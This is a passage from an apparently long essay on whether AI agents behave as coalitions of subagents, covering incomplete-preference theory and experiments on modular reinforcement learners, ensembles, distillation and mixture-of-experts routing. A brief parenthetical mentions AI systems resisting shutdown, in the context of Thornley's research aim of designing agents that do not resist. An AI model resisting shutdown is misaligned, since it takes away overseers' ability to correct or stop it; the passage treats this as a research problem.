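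A commenter raised a harder case, in which two people are slowly dying on a desert island and a rescue boat has room for only one. The pizza contract works because each member's gains on some swaps make up for losses on others, but nothing can make up for being left behind. A fair lottery for the seat would still be better for both than a fight that might kill them, but only if the loser would accept the result.

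### Whether agents have to close their gaps

Thornley replied that the waste in the pizza example comes from the veto rule, not from the gaps in the agent's preferences. Under that rule, the agent considers only the next swap. Suppose John and David act as one agent, hold a mushroom pizza, and know they can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The veto rule leaves them with mushroom. Thornley proposes that the agent instead rule out any sequence of swaps if another available sequence has a result that every member likes at least as much and at least one member prefers, then choose freely among the rest. This excludes staying with mushroom, since both members prefer pepperoni. The agent can end up with either anchovy or pepperoni, and it still has no preference between them.

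Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore faces a dilemma. If an agent can see a better sequence of swaps, it will take it under Thornley's rule without any contract, and if it can't, it won't know that it has missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Someone else who could see the problem might complete the agent's preferences for it. Thornley accepts this as an interesting result, but the usual claim is that capable agents will complete their own preferences to avoid losing out.

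Even a designer with foresight may gain nothing by completing an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B but must take one. Half the time, taking B would later let it trade up to an improved version of A, and the other half, taking A would later let it trade up to an improved B. If the designer makes the agent always take A, or always take B, it will miss the improved version half the time. The same is true if the designer leaves its preferences incomplete and lets it choose at random.

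Wentworth answered that real agents can plan ahead but rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley replied by treating an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose that if Dana turns down the accounting job, she has a 10% chance of getting it later with the raise and a 90% chance of ending up in music. On average, this gamble scores 9 for love and 1.1 for money. At one end of her range of exchange rates, the gamble scores 4.26 overall and the accounting job scores 6, while at the other end the gamble scores 5.84 and the job scores 4. Dana has a gap here too, so she can choose either option without acting against her preferences.

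Another commenter thought this allowed the waste again. The gamble might leave Dana with a better version of the accounting job, and otherwise it leaves her with a job she doesn't consider any worse. Philosophers disagree about related cases. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains the accounting offer and which contains the music offer, and someone then adds a dollar to the right-hand envelope. However the coin landed, the envelopes contain different jobs, so Dana wouldn't prefer the right-hand one if she could see inside both. But the right-hand envelope gives her the same chance of each job as the left-hand one, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that rationality requires her to prefer it.

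If they are right, an agent with gaps in its preferences should also prefer John and David's new mix of pizzas to the old one, because it replaces some of the chance of mushroom with a chance of pepperoni. But it can prefer the new mix without ranking anchovy against either topping. So pressure to stop wasting opportunities doesn't necessarily push an agent to complete its preferences.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) set out to prove that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without losing anything because of them. He started from Strong Maximality, a rule Richard Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under this rule, an agent discards any option that is worse than another, then any option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies the rule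 to plans. It also requires the agent to pick, among the plans that are acceptable now, one that was not worse than any other such plan it could have chosen earlier.

Suppose Dana leaves an accounting job that pays $60,000 for a job in music, and is then offered another accounting job at $59,000. She has no preference between the music job and either accounting job, so each swap looks acceptable by itself, but together they would cost her $1,000. Under Petersen's rule, she would refuse the second swap because she could have kept the better accounting job. He proves that agents who follow the rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when they are uncertain about what will happen. The rule also never makes them choose against their preferences.

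### How much of the gap survives

As a side effect of Petersen's rule, Dana must now turn down the $59,000 accounting job in favor of music, although she has no preference between them. With enough such cases, she might behave just like someone with complete preferences. Petersen calls this problem trammelling.

He and Eric Chen argue that it doesn't arise for agents who know what choices lie ahead. They imagine a mule that is hungry and thirsty and can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up. But we learn only which plan it picked, and it could just as well have picked the other.

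This argument doesn't cover awareness growth, when agents face choices they had never thought of. Petersen proves two results for these agents, both of which leave out chance events. If the unforeseen choices involve only options the agent already knew about, no trammelling occurs. If new options turn up, trammelling can occur, but only up to a permanent limit. Suppose jobs fall into classes, and Dana can rank any two jobs in the same class but has a gap between any two in different classes. After turning down $60,000 as an accountant, she must refuse an unexpected offer of $59,000, but an offer of $61,000 leaves her free to choose. However many unexpected offers she gets, she stays free to choose between the best job in each class, so if there are three classes, at least three jobs are always free of trammelling.

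The limit applies only when the options divide into separate classes, and in many ordinary cases of incomplete preferences they don't. Most musicians would probably become accountants for a large enough salary. If Dana prefers accounting at $1 million to music, she can compare that job with both music and accounting at $60,000, although she can't compare those two with each other. The jobs no longer divide into separate classes, so the theorem doesn't apply. The five pizzas don't divide into classes either, because John and David both put sausage first and cheese last.

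Wentworth took a couple of months to work through the proofs and then objected to the way Petersen had defined trammelling. As he saw it, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. All the trammelling simply happens at once, at the beginning. It doesn't help that nobody knew in advance which plan the agent would pick, if what matters is how the agent then behaves. (Thornley needs the gaps to affect behavior, because he hopes to use them to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.)

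Petersen replied that the agent still behaves differently from any agent with complete preferences. Dana, offered accounting, accounting with a raise, or music, might choose music today and accounting with a raise tomorrow. If Dana valued those two equally, music with a raise should beat accounting with a raise every time, but it doesn't.

By the end of their exchange, Wentworth and Petersen had narrowed their dispute to whether an agent that follows the rule would show a preference gap in its behavior, for example by refusing to pay to switch between two options in either direction. Wentworth called this his main crux. Petersen thought his results gave some grounds for optimism, but he hadn't yet proved anything about agents that met all of Thornley's other requirements. Wentworth's test is probably also the better one for subagents, since a gap that never affects an agent's behavior can't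 be a sign of conflict inside it.

Thornley also admits that an agent may have no reason to preserve the gaps in its preferences. If it has no preference between music and accounting, it won't mind acquiring one, because either job was already acceptable. So the gaps can last if nothing disturbs them, but the agent might not resist a small push to close them.

This helps Ngo less than it seems to, because Petersen's results are about a single agent that happens to have incomplete preferences. Petersen distinguishes this from building an agent out of subagents, and he regards collusion among the subagents as the major initial hurdle for that approach. When the gaps in an agent's preferences come from subagents with their own interests, rather than from vague values or uncertain beliefs, the subagents have a reason to make a deal, and the argument for merging applies again. Lasting gaps are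 therefore easiest to defend in agents that aren't made of subagents.

### When a new concept arrives

The members of a committee can make contracts only about what they can describe, which is the best reason to think that a committee might last. Suppose a courier has one subagent that wants to avoid heavy lifting and another that wants to save fuel. Neither has ever distinguished mass from weight. On Earth, the parcels that are hard to lift also take the most fuel to get moving, so the subagents agree to refuse any parcel that weighs more than 30 kilograms. Then the courier takes a job on the Moon. A 60-kilogram crate there is as easy to lift as a 10-kilogram crate on Earth, but it is as hard to get moving as it would be on Earth. The first subagent wants to accept the crate and the second wants to refuse it. Their contract doesn't settle the disagreement, because "weighs" could refer to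 either mass or weight.

John and David could have planned for this by agreeing on a procedure, such as rating any new topping when they first taste it and adding up their ratings. But each would have a reason to exaggerate, which is the problem Ngo's markets and votes are meant to solve. Rating also requires each member to know how much it likes the new option, which is hard when a new concept has unsettled its goal.

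An agent that keeps learning new concepts might therefore keep opening new gaps, and its subagents would never finish merging if they renegotiated more slowly than they learned. This fits Ngo's view that realistic agents are far from the limit where coalitions and unitary agents converge. But the argument assumes that the agent already has separate subagents. A unitary courier who cared about both effort and fuel would also need to rethink the 30-kilogram limit, but could do so by asking how much each matters, without any bargaining.

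None of these results explains where new concepts come from. Wentworth's committee, the economists' theorems and the pizza contract all start with a fixed set of options, and in Petersen's model the new options simply appear. The courier's disagreement results from a new concept, whereas Ngo's argument requires disagreement to help create new concepts. Disagreement might sometimes do this. If two subagents who have always agreed about parcels start vetoing each other's choices on the Moon, the vetoes could be the first sign that "weight" covers two different things. But a single agent would get a similar warning when the crate turned out to be easy to lift but the fuel bill didn't fall.

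## Experiments comparing several learners with one

Researchers can test part of this dispute by comparing the performance of two versions of an agent, one with a single learner and one with several. The closest test of separate interests comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares an agent with one learner for all its needs to an agent with a separate learner for each need.

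### A learner for each need

The agent moves around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. We can think of them as food, water, salt and warmth. The agent has an internal store of each, which should be at 5 but starts at 0.5 and drains a little with every step. Standing where food is plentiful fills the food store while the other three keep draining. The agent sees only the nearest squares and the levels of its stores, and it has to learn in a single run of 30,000 steps.

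In one version, a single learner estimates how much reward will follow from each move. Its reward depends on how much closer the four stores, taken together, have come to their targets. The other version has four learners that all see the same information, but each gets a reward only for its own store. The agent adds their estimates and takes the move with the highest total. If the food learner rates north 3 and east 1, the water learner rates north 0 and east 2.5, and the other two rate both moves 0, the totals are 3 and 3.5, so the agent goes east.

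Dulberg and colleagues gave each version about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so the computation per step was roughly equal. In both versions, they set the weight on future rewards to the value that best suited the single learner, which should have favored that learner.

Programs like these usually begin by moving at random, so that they don't settle too early on a mediocre habit. The single learner benefited from a long random period, but the four learners did at least as well as the best single learners even when that period was cut to one step. Dulberg and colleagues think this is because the learners explore for each other. When the agent goes to food because it is hungry, the water learner also learns about places it would not have chosen.

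Halfway through another set of runs, the researchers fixed the fourth store at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. Over 50 runs of each version, the single learner's other three stores moved away from their targets and did not clearly recover. The four learners kept those three stores steady, possibly because each can learn to ignore readings that don't affect its own reward.

Another possible reason is the formula that combined the four needs into one reward. It rewarded the agent for reducing its distance from its targets, calculated by raising each store's gap to the fourth power, adding the results and taking the square root. Suppose food is 2 below its target and the other stores are on target. A meal that halves the gap reduces the distance from √16 = 4 to √1 = 1, for a reward of 3. Once the fourth store is stuck at 15 above its target, the same meal reduces the distance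 from √(50,625 + 16) to √(50,625 + 1), for a reward of about 0.03. A separate food learner would still get 3, and so would a single learner whose reward was the plain sum of the four separate rewards. Comparing that single learner with the four separate learners would therefore be a fairer test of separate interests.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the journal version of this work, extended the comparison to a variety of environments. The agents with separate learners again explored without prompting and coped better with change. They also kept their stores better balanced as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes the last two advantages to better exploration and a more efficient representation of the world.

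These agents are plural in interests by the misreporting test, because the water learner would get more water if it multiplied its estimates by ten. But the training only teaches each learner to predict its own reward accurately, so the learners never exaggerate or bargain. The researchers also judged both versions by one overall score, the average distance from the targets. The result gives Ngo's view some support, because parts with different goals made the whole agent more adaptable. Wyeth can reply that the parts did this by serving a single objective well.

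Other experiments make it less clear that the separate rewards caused the improvement. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* compares navigating agents whose networks have specialized modules with agents whose networks don't. The modular agents were better at working out whether to trust what they saw or their own prediction of where they should be. The non-modular agents still did worse on unfamiliar tasks after ten times as much training. All the modules served the same goal, so dividing the network into specialized parts helped even without separate rewards.

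*CURIOUS* (2018) reports the opposite result. A simulated robot arm had to learn several types of goal, and one network that handled every type outperformed a set of separate experts. This was probably because the single network could reuse what it had learned about one type of goal for another, though it was also more prone to forgetting. In Dulberg's grid, by contrast, knowing where the food is is little help in finding the water. Separate learners may therefore do best when needs conflict and share little, and worse when a concept learned for one purpose is useful for another. That is a problem for Ngo, because useful new concepts often apply to many tasks.

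Learning from other learners' choices can also hurt performance. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found that individual members of a group of reinforcement learners that pool their experience could perform much worse than a learner trained alone. If ten members take equal turns, each gets 90% of its experience from choices it didn't make. Neither a larger memory nor a smaller group reliably solved the problem.

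Adding modules doesn't help if the agent doesn't use them. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, added three self-monitoring modules to agents that had to survive among predators, and found no significant benefit over 20 runs, even in changing environments. The modules' outputs had become nearly constant and made no difference to the agent's decisions. Xie concludes that such modules should be part of how the agent makes decisions, which resembles Wyeth's condition that the parts' compromise must decide what the whole does.

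### Why averaging helps

Most experiments that compare several learners with one use ensembles, groups of models that make a joint prediction, usually by averaging. The members of a deep ensemble are neural networks that typically share a design and training data. They differ because each starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order.

When the measure of error is the squared distance from the truth, an exact formula explains why averaging works:

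ensemble error = average member error − disagreement

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the members' predictions and the ensemble's prediction. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be 20 degrees, and two models predict 17 and 21. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5. The ensemble predicts the mean, 19, and each member is 2 degrees away, so the disagreement is 4. The ensemble's squared error is 5 − 4 = 1. If the models had predicted 17 and 19, their average squared error would still be 5, but the disagreement would be only 1 and the ensemble's squared error would be 4.

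The ensemble can't do worse than its average member on this measure, but it can do worse than its best one. In the second case, the model that predicted 19 has an error of 1.

Majority votes have no such guarantee. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) gives a version of the formula in which disagreement reduces the error when the majority is right and increases it when the majority is wrong. If three models answer three questions and each misses a different one, the majority is right every time. But if each gets only one right, and a different one, the majority is wrong every time, even though the average model gets a third right.

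Members of an ensemble make different predictions, but they don't have different goals. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) interprets a deep ensemble as an exact form of Bayesian averaging, which would mean that its members represent different hypotheses. Even if that interpretation is wrong, no member gains by misreporting its prediction.

Wyeth and Ngo discussed random forests, an older kind of ensemble. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which classifies a case through a series of tests, such as whether a patient is over 60 and whether the patient has a fever. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the data, and its tests are chosen from random subsets of the possible ones. Wyeth accepted that forests work well for some problems but didn't consider them very coalitional, because they have only one level of parts and he thought the individual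 trees, which he called "stumps", were too weak to resemble factions with values of their own.

Stumps, which are trees with only one split, are more typical of boosting, a method that trains each new member to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Trees in a random forest are usually deep, and a single one can be fairly capable. Wyeth's conclusion still holds, because every tree predicts the same target and has no stake in the outcome of the vote.

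The randomness helps by making the trees' errors less correlated. If 100 trees have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, their average has an error variance of 0.01. If the errors of every pair of trees have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 0.3 + 0.7/100 ≈ 0.31, and adding more trees can't bring it below 0.3.

### Training members separately or together

Training each member of a neural network ensemble on its own error often works better than training the members together on the error of their average, even though the average is what matters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, tried both methods on photographs from 100 categories. They also trained a single network to copy the ensemble's predictions, a technique called distillation. The table gives the percentage of new photographs that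 each method classified correctly.

| | One network | Ten trained separately | Ten trained together | One trained to copy the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7 | 76.9 | 68.9 | 73.7 |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 73.2 | 79.0 |
| A model with fixed features | 31.9 (best of ten) | 38.3 | 41.5 | 31.4 |

The first two rows show standard image networks, which learn which features to look for in a picture. Ten such networks trained together did worse than one alone, although they had ten times as many parameters. The model in the last row can only adjust how much weight it gives to each of a fixed set of features, and for that model training together worked best. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves a related result for models with random, fixed features. When such models are large enough to fit their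 training data perfectly, an ensemble of them quickly becomes equivalent to a single model with the same total number of parameters.

Separate training therefore seems to help most when networks have to find their own features, which is the part of these experiments closest to concept invention. But it helps by keeping the networks apart while they learn, with no bargaining or even communication between them.

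Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, confirmed the pattern on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. For each of eight network designs, they trained one group of networks separately and an equal number together. The separately trained networks scored higher for all eight designs, by about 4 to 14 percentage points. For example, five ResNet-18 networks scored 68.1% when trained separately and 62.7% when trained together.

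This experiment is close to the test that would favor Ngo, in which only the rewards differ and the modules and computation stay the same. However, the separately trained networks all had the same target. So the experiment shows that judging parts individually can work better than judging them as a group, but it doesn't show that giving them different goals helps.

Jeffares and colleagues blame a failure they call learner collusion. If two models both correctly predict 20 degrees, one can change its prediction to 10 and the other to 30 without changing their average. Joint training doesn't penalize this, and it counts as a large increase in disagreement under the formula. They found signs of this false diversity in experiments on tables of data. Correcting for each member's constant tendency to predict too high or too low typically removed about half of the disagreement in jointly trained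 ensembles. Removing a few members also damaged these ensembles' performance unusually badly, because the remaining members no longer canceled each other's errors.

Two papers from late 2026 dispute this explanation. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) points out that joint training doesn't reward collusion either. Moving the predictions to 10 and 30 adds 100 to the disagreement and 100 to the average member error, so the ensemble's error stays the same. The paper attributes the problem to the particular networks or tasks instead. It also reports record results from similar joint training in a system that decodes speech from brain recordings made without surgery.

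*Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (2026) traces the failure to an earlier stage, the training itself. In its experiments, joint training did worse even on the training data, where false diversity should do no harm. Members can divide the work in many ways that produce the same average, which the paper argues makes a good solution hard to find. A compromise between joint and separate training did better.

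Rewarding disagreement directly can be worse still. *Virtual neural networks* (2026) describes a system of many small networks that share one body. With an added reward for diversity, the system did no better than random guessing. Without that reward, the networks became diverse on their own when diversity was useful.

"Collusion" here means that the networks' errors cancel out under a single objective. It does not imply that subagents are scheming together, since these networks have nothing to gain from that. Seeing two modules pull hard in opposite directions therefore would not show that they had opposing interests.

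### Moving an ensemble into one network

The last column of the table suggests that a single network can hold much of what an ensemble has learned. Across six designs, the single-network copies kept about 40% to 84% of the ensemble's advantage on the 100-category photographs.

Allen-Zhu and Li explain this with what they call multi-view data. A picture of a car may show both wheels and headlights, and either is usually enough to identify the car. A network that has learned to recognize wheels gets nearly all the training pictures right, so further training teaches it little about headlights, and it fails on a new picture that hides the wheels. Another network may learn about headlights first. Together, the two networks can identify a car by either feature.

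The ensemble's predictions also contain more information than ordinary labels do. If a picture of a cat includes something that looks like a headlight, the ensemble's prediction might be 90% cat and 10% car. A network trained to match those numbers must also learn to recognize headlights. For a simplified type of network and data, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the ensemble and a single network trained to copy it both have error rates at most about one-fiftieth that of a single network trained on ordinary labels.

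On this account, the single network had room for both features, but ordinary training did too little to make it learn the second. A defender of Ngo could say that discovering the features took several learners. However, Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that a new network trained to copy just one earlier network has an error rate of at most 0.26μ, about half the earlier network's. So training networks one after another can achieve some of the benefit of training several in parallel.

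More recent work shows that training several models can work better than training one when text is limited. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how best to train a language model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They used 200 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the trend in their results, they estimated that a single model's loss would approach 3.43 as the model grew, which means it would be as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among about 31 equally likely ones. The loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would approach 3.34, or about 28 equally likely tokens, as more models were added. With settings chosen to suit the ensemble, the estimate fell to 3.27, or about 26 tokens.

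These limits are extrapolations, but a real ensemble of only three models did better than the estimated limit for a single one. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond a certain total size, training two small models beats training one model twice as large. The settings that worked best for a large ensemble also made each member overfit more, meaning that it learned more of the accidental details of its training text and did worse on its own.

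Kim and colleagues then trained one 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an ensemble of eight, along with the original text. It reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained normally and 3.32 for the ensemble. The single model therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of the size, although producing it took much more computation.

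Several 2026 studies suggest that ensembles do better when text is scarce. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained on 100 million tokens and used ensembles and better-tuned training to reduce the effective number of tokens the model was choosing among by 14%. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that ensembles beat larger single models trained on the same text and could go through it more times before overfitting. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) also compares ensembles with larger single models at equal training computation. It finds that the gap in loss between them generally narrows, and suggests on that basis that ensembles may be useful for scaling up larger models.

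An agent in an unfamiliar domain is in a similar position, because it has little experience to learn from and may have plenty of time to think. This is a good practical reason to keep several models, but not to give them separate interests, since all the models in these experiments had the same objective.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Ngo's claim is about robustness, so it matters whether ensembles perform better than single models when the data change. In 2022, the best evidence suggested that they had no special advantage. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared an ensemble of four image networks with one larger network that was equally accurate on familiar pictures. The two also did equally well on a new set of pictures, and they tended to improve on a single small network for the same individual pictures.

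Abe and colleagues also examined more than 200 single networks and found that accuracy on familiar pictures largely predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Ensembles fitted the same pattern, even when their members had different designs. An ensemble was more robust than one of its members only to the extent that a single network as accurate as the ensemble on familiar pictures would have been. The comparison matched ensembles and single networks on accuracy but not on computation, and Abe and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to random forests.

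Newer results are mixed. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble did best on badly corrupted pictures, while a single network classified only 56% of them correctly. But the ensemble also used more computation, because it consisted of several full-sized networks. A design that saved computation by sharing most parameters among its members behaved much like a single network. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) finds that five networks were little better than one at estimating their own uncertainty, on both familiar and unfamiliar parts of a graph of linked data. In *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (2025), an ensemble was the most accurate method on a classification task at every level of corruption, but its errors were consistently higher than those of the other methods when the task was to predict a number.

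By the error formula, averaging models helps little when they all make similar errors. Suppose two weather models have learned only from mild winters, and they predict 4 and 6 degrees on a day when the temperature falls to −10. Their squared errors are 196 and 256, which average 226, but their disagreement is 1, so averaging their predictions reduces the error only to 225. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) warns that models often fail together when conditions change. It proposes a way to weight the models that held up better than plain averaging, especially under severe changes.

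Forcing ensemble members to differ doesn't seem to solve the problem alone. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), an ensemble of language models trained to make different predictions did no better on unfamiliar text than one whose members differed only by chance.

Members with a common origin may be especially prone to shared mistakes. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that networks adapted from the same pre-trained model tend to be too similar for averaging to help much. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a more extreme case, where several small classifiers share one fixed representation of the input and can drift towards the same predictions. Subagents inside one AI system would probably share much of their training too. If all of them lack a concept, a vote or a market among them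 won't reveal that it is missing.

### Why these experiments don't test concept invention

Dulberg's agents receive separate readings for food and water from the start, so they never have to discover that these are different needs. A closer test would combine the two into one reading, much as the everyday idea of weight combines mass with the pull of gravity. Researchers could then measure how quickly each version of the agent learned to tell the two needs apart. Separate rewards might help, because the same reading would have different consequences for the food learner and the water learner.

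The modules are also usually fixed in advance. *Cooperative and Competitive Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* describes a system in which simple learners help a complex one learn faster. The system can't perform well if none of the modules its designers supplied suits the task, and it can't add one.

Image classifiers learn new features, such as the wheels and headlights in Allen-Zhu and Li's account, but people decide which distinctions are worth making when they choose the categories and label the pictures.

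*When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* describes an experiment that comes nearer to the problem, though it involves only one learner at a time. An agent first learned to act in a two-dimensional world. When the researchers enlarged that world, the agent's experience cut its average learning time from 73 seconds to 8. When they added a third dimension instead, the agent took 6.7 seconds and an agent whose knowledge they had scrambled took 6.8, so the experience gave no measurable advantage. Even here, the researchers supplied the new dimension, and the agent only had to learn to use it.

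## What mixture-of-experts models show

In his reply to Ngo, Wyeth argued that the best machine learning systems don't look very coalitional. One of his examples was the mixture of experts, a neural network design that splits some of a model's layers into many sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. He wrote that such models "don't seem to be worth the cost." Developers have since adopted the design so widely that this claim no longer holds for large language models. Whether that supports Ngo's view depends on how much the experts resemble bargaining parts.

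### Cost and adoption

A dense model uses all its parameters to process every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. The total parameter count limits how much a mixture-of-experts model can store, and the much smaller active count, the number of parameters used per token, largely determines the computation per token. The table gives both counts for some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

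| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 11% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4% |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6% |

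The counts for Mixtral come from the review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), those for GPT-OSS and Qwen3 from *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026), and those for DeepSeek from *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The rest come from the models' own reports, *Kimi K2* (2025), *Kimi K3* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026). At its release, K2-Horizon ranked first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and multi-step tasks, and it had fewer active parameters than all but one of the models it was compared with.

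Adoption could partly reflect fashion, so comparisons of training computation are better evidence. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. It can outperform dense models that took six to seven times as much computation to train. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) notes that equal active parameter counts don't guarantee equal computation, so matching models by active parameters is less reliable. Studies such as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) and *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) now examine how best to configure the experts.

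The remaining drawbacks are mostly practical. All the experts must stay in memory, even though few run at a time. Moonshot AI's Kimi team, which built K3, recommends running it on 64 or more accelerator chips (Kimi, 2026).

Mixture-of-experts models also depend more on fresh data than dense models do. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that they overfit more than dense models with the same number of active parameters when training repeats data. Ensembles, by contrast, helped most when text was scarce. Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, far more experience than an agent in an unfamiliar domain would have. The commercial success of these models is therefore weak evidence about how such an agent should work.

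### How the router works

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. In a layer with experts, a router multiplies this list by a table of learned weights to get a score for each expert. The experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the higher-scoring experts.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A, B, C and D, and runs two of them for each token. For one token, the router scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, so A and B run. Dividing A's and B's scores by their sum, 1.5, gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If A outputs (10, 0) and B outputs (5, 5), the layer's output is 0.6 × (10, 0) + 0.4 × (5, 5) = (8, 2). The model adds this to the token's list of numbers and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and experts. C and D don't run for this token, which saves computation.

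Kimi K3 works on the same principle at a much larger scale. According to its model card, 92 of its 93 layers have experts, and each of these layers runs 16 of its 896 experts for each token, plus two shared experts that always run. Based on the dimensions in *GC-MoE K3* (2026), each of the 896 experts has 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 parameters, or about 33 million, which is roughly 1/85,000 of the model.

Mixtral had only eight experts in each layer. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that designers moved towards more and smaller experts partly because a few large ones tend to relearn the same common skills. Mixture-of-experts models have therefore succeeded while moving away from Wyeth's condition that the parts of a coalition be large enough, relative to the whole, to count as negotiators.

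If nothing prevents it, a router may send most tokens to a few experts, while the rest learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. One remedy, called load balancing, adds a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. K3's router instead adds a correction to each expert's score when it chooses which ones to run. If B has been getting too many tokens and C too few, the corrections might be −0.2 for B and +0.2 for C. C then scores 0.5 to B's 0.4, so it runs alongside A. The weights still come from the uncorrected scores, so A gets 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 and C gets 0.25.

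Load balancing is almost the opposite of a market, because it can take tokens away from an expert just for receiving a lot of them. In the auction for actions, a hypothesis that delivered what it promised kept its money, and so its influence. The first few layers of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) don't even have a learned router. A fixed formula assigns each token to experts by its identity alone, so the same token goes to the same experts in every sentence.

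### One loss for every expert

Training adjusts the router and the experts together to reduce a single measure of error, the loss, plus any balancing terms. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) gives the equations for a reinforcement learning agent whose experts each estimate how much reward will follow from a situation. The agent's estimate is the weighted sum of theirs, and the loss depends only on how far that sum is from its target.

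Suppose A estimates 10 with a weight of 0.6 and B estimates 5 with a weight of 0.4, so the weighted sum is 8, but the target is 9. Training then raises both experts' estimates, and raises A's by more because A has more weight. But A's estimate was already too high, and training would have lowered it towards 9 if A were rewarded for its own accuracy. Training also increases A's weight, because that brings the sum closer to 9. Each change improves the combined estimate, even when it makes an individual expert less accurate.

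Parts like these can still do things that a fixed average can't. In *Peirce in the Machine*, Rushing (2025) argues that mixtures of experts often predict better than Bayesian methods because they can represent a wider range of functions, although the Bayesian methods have stronger guarantees. Joe and Carl, who each understand only half of the magician's coin flips, show how this might work. A router that receives whether a flip is odd or even can use Joe's forecasts for the odd flips and Carl's for the even ones, which gives a combined forecast that neither could make alone. Rushing treats this as a way of constructing hypotheses. It is closer to recombining existing ideas than to inventing a concept, but it shows that parts can contribute to a new hypothesis without having different goals.

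### What the experts specialize in

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Specialization* that the models they tested rely heavily on the same few experts in every subject, although the name "mixture of experts" suggests that each expert specializes in one, such as law or biology. They gave three models exam questions from nine fields and recorded how much weight the routers gave each expert. In the layers they highlight, a group of two to five experts received between 30% and 70% of the total weight across all fields. They call such a group a standing committee. Its members tend to handle words like "the" and "which" as well as question marks, while technical terms are spread more widely among the other experts.

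When the researchers suppressed the committee in a single layer of one model, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer. But they didn't systematically compare this with suppressing other experts, so some of the drop may be what suppressing any heavily used part would cause. They also measured routing mainly at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions often end the same way whatever the subject, which may make the subjects look more alike than they are.

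Other researchers found more specialization by looking for narrower tasks. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used a language model to label hundreds of experts from passages in which each was highly active, then checked the labels on new passages. Many experts had specific tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) examines 8,192 experts and classes about 15% as clear specialists in a single category of words. Another 12% mostly handle very common tokens and stray fragments created when the model splits up text.

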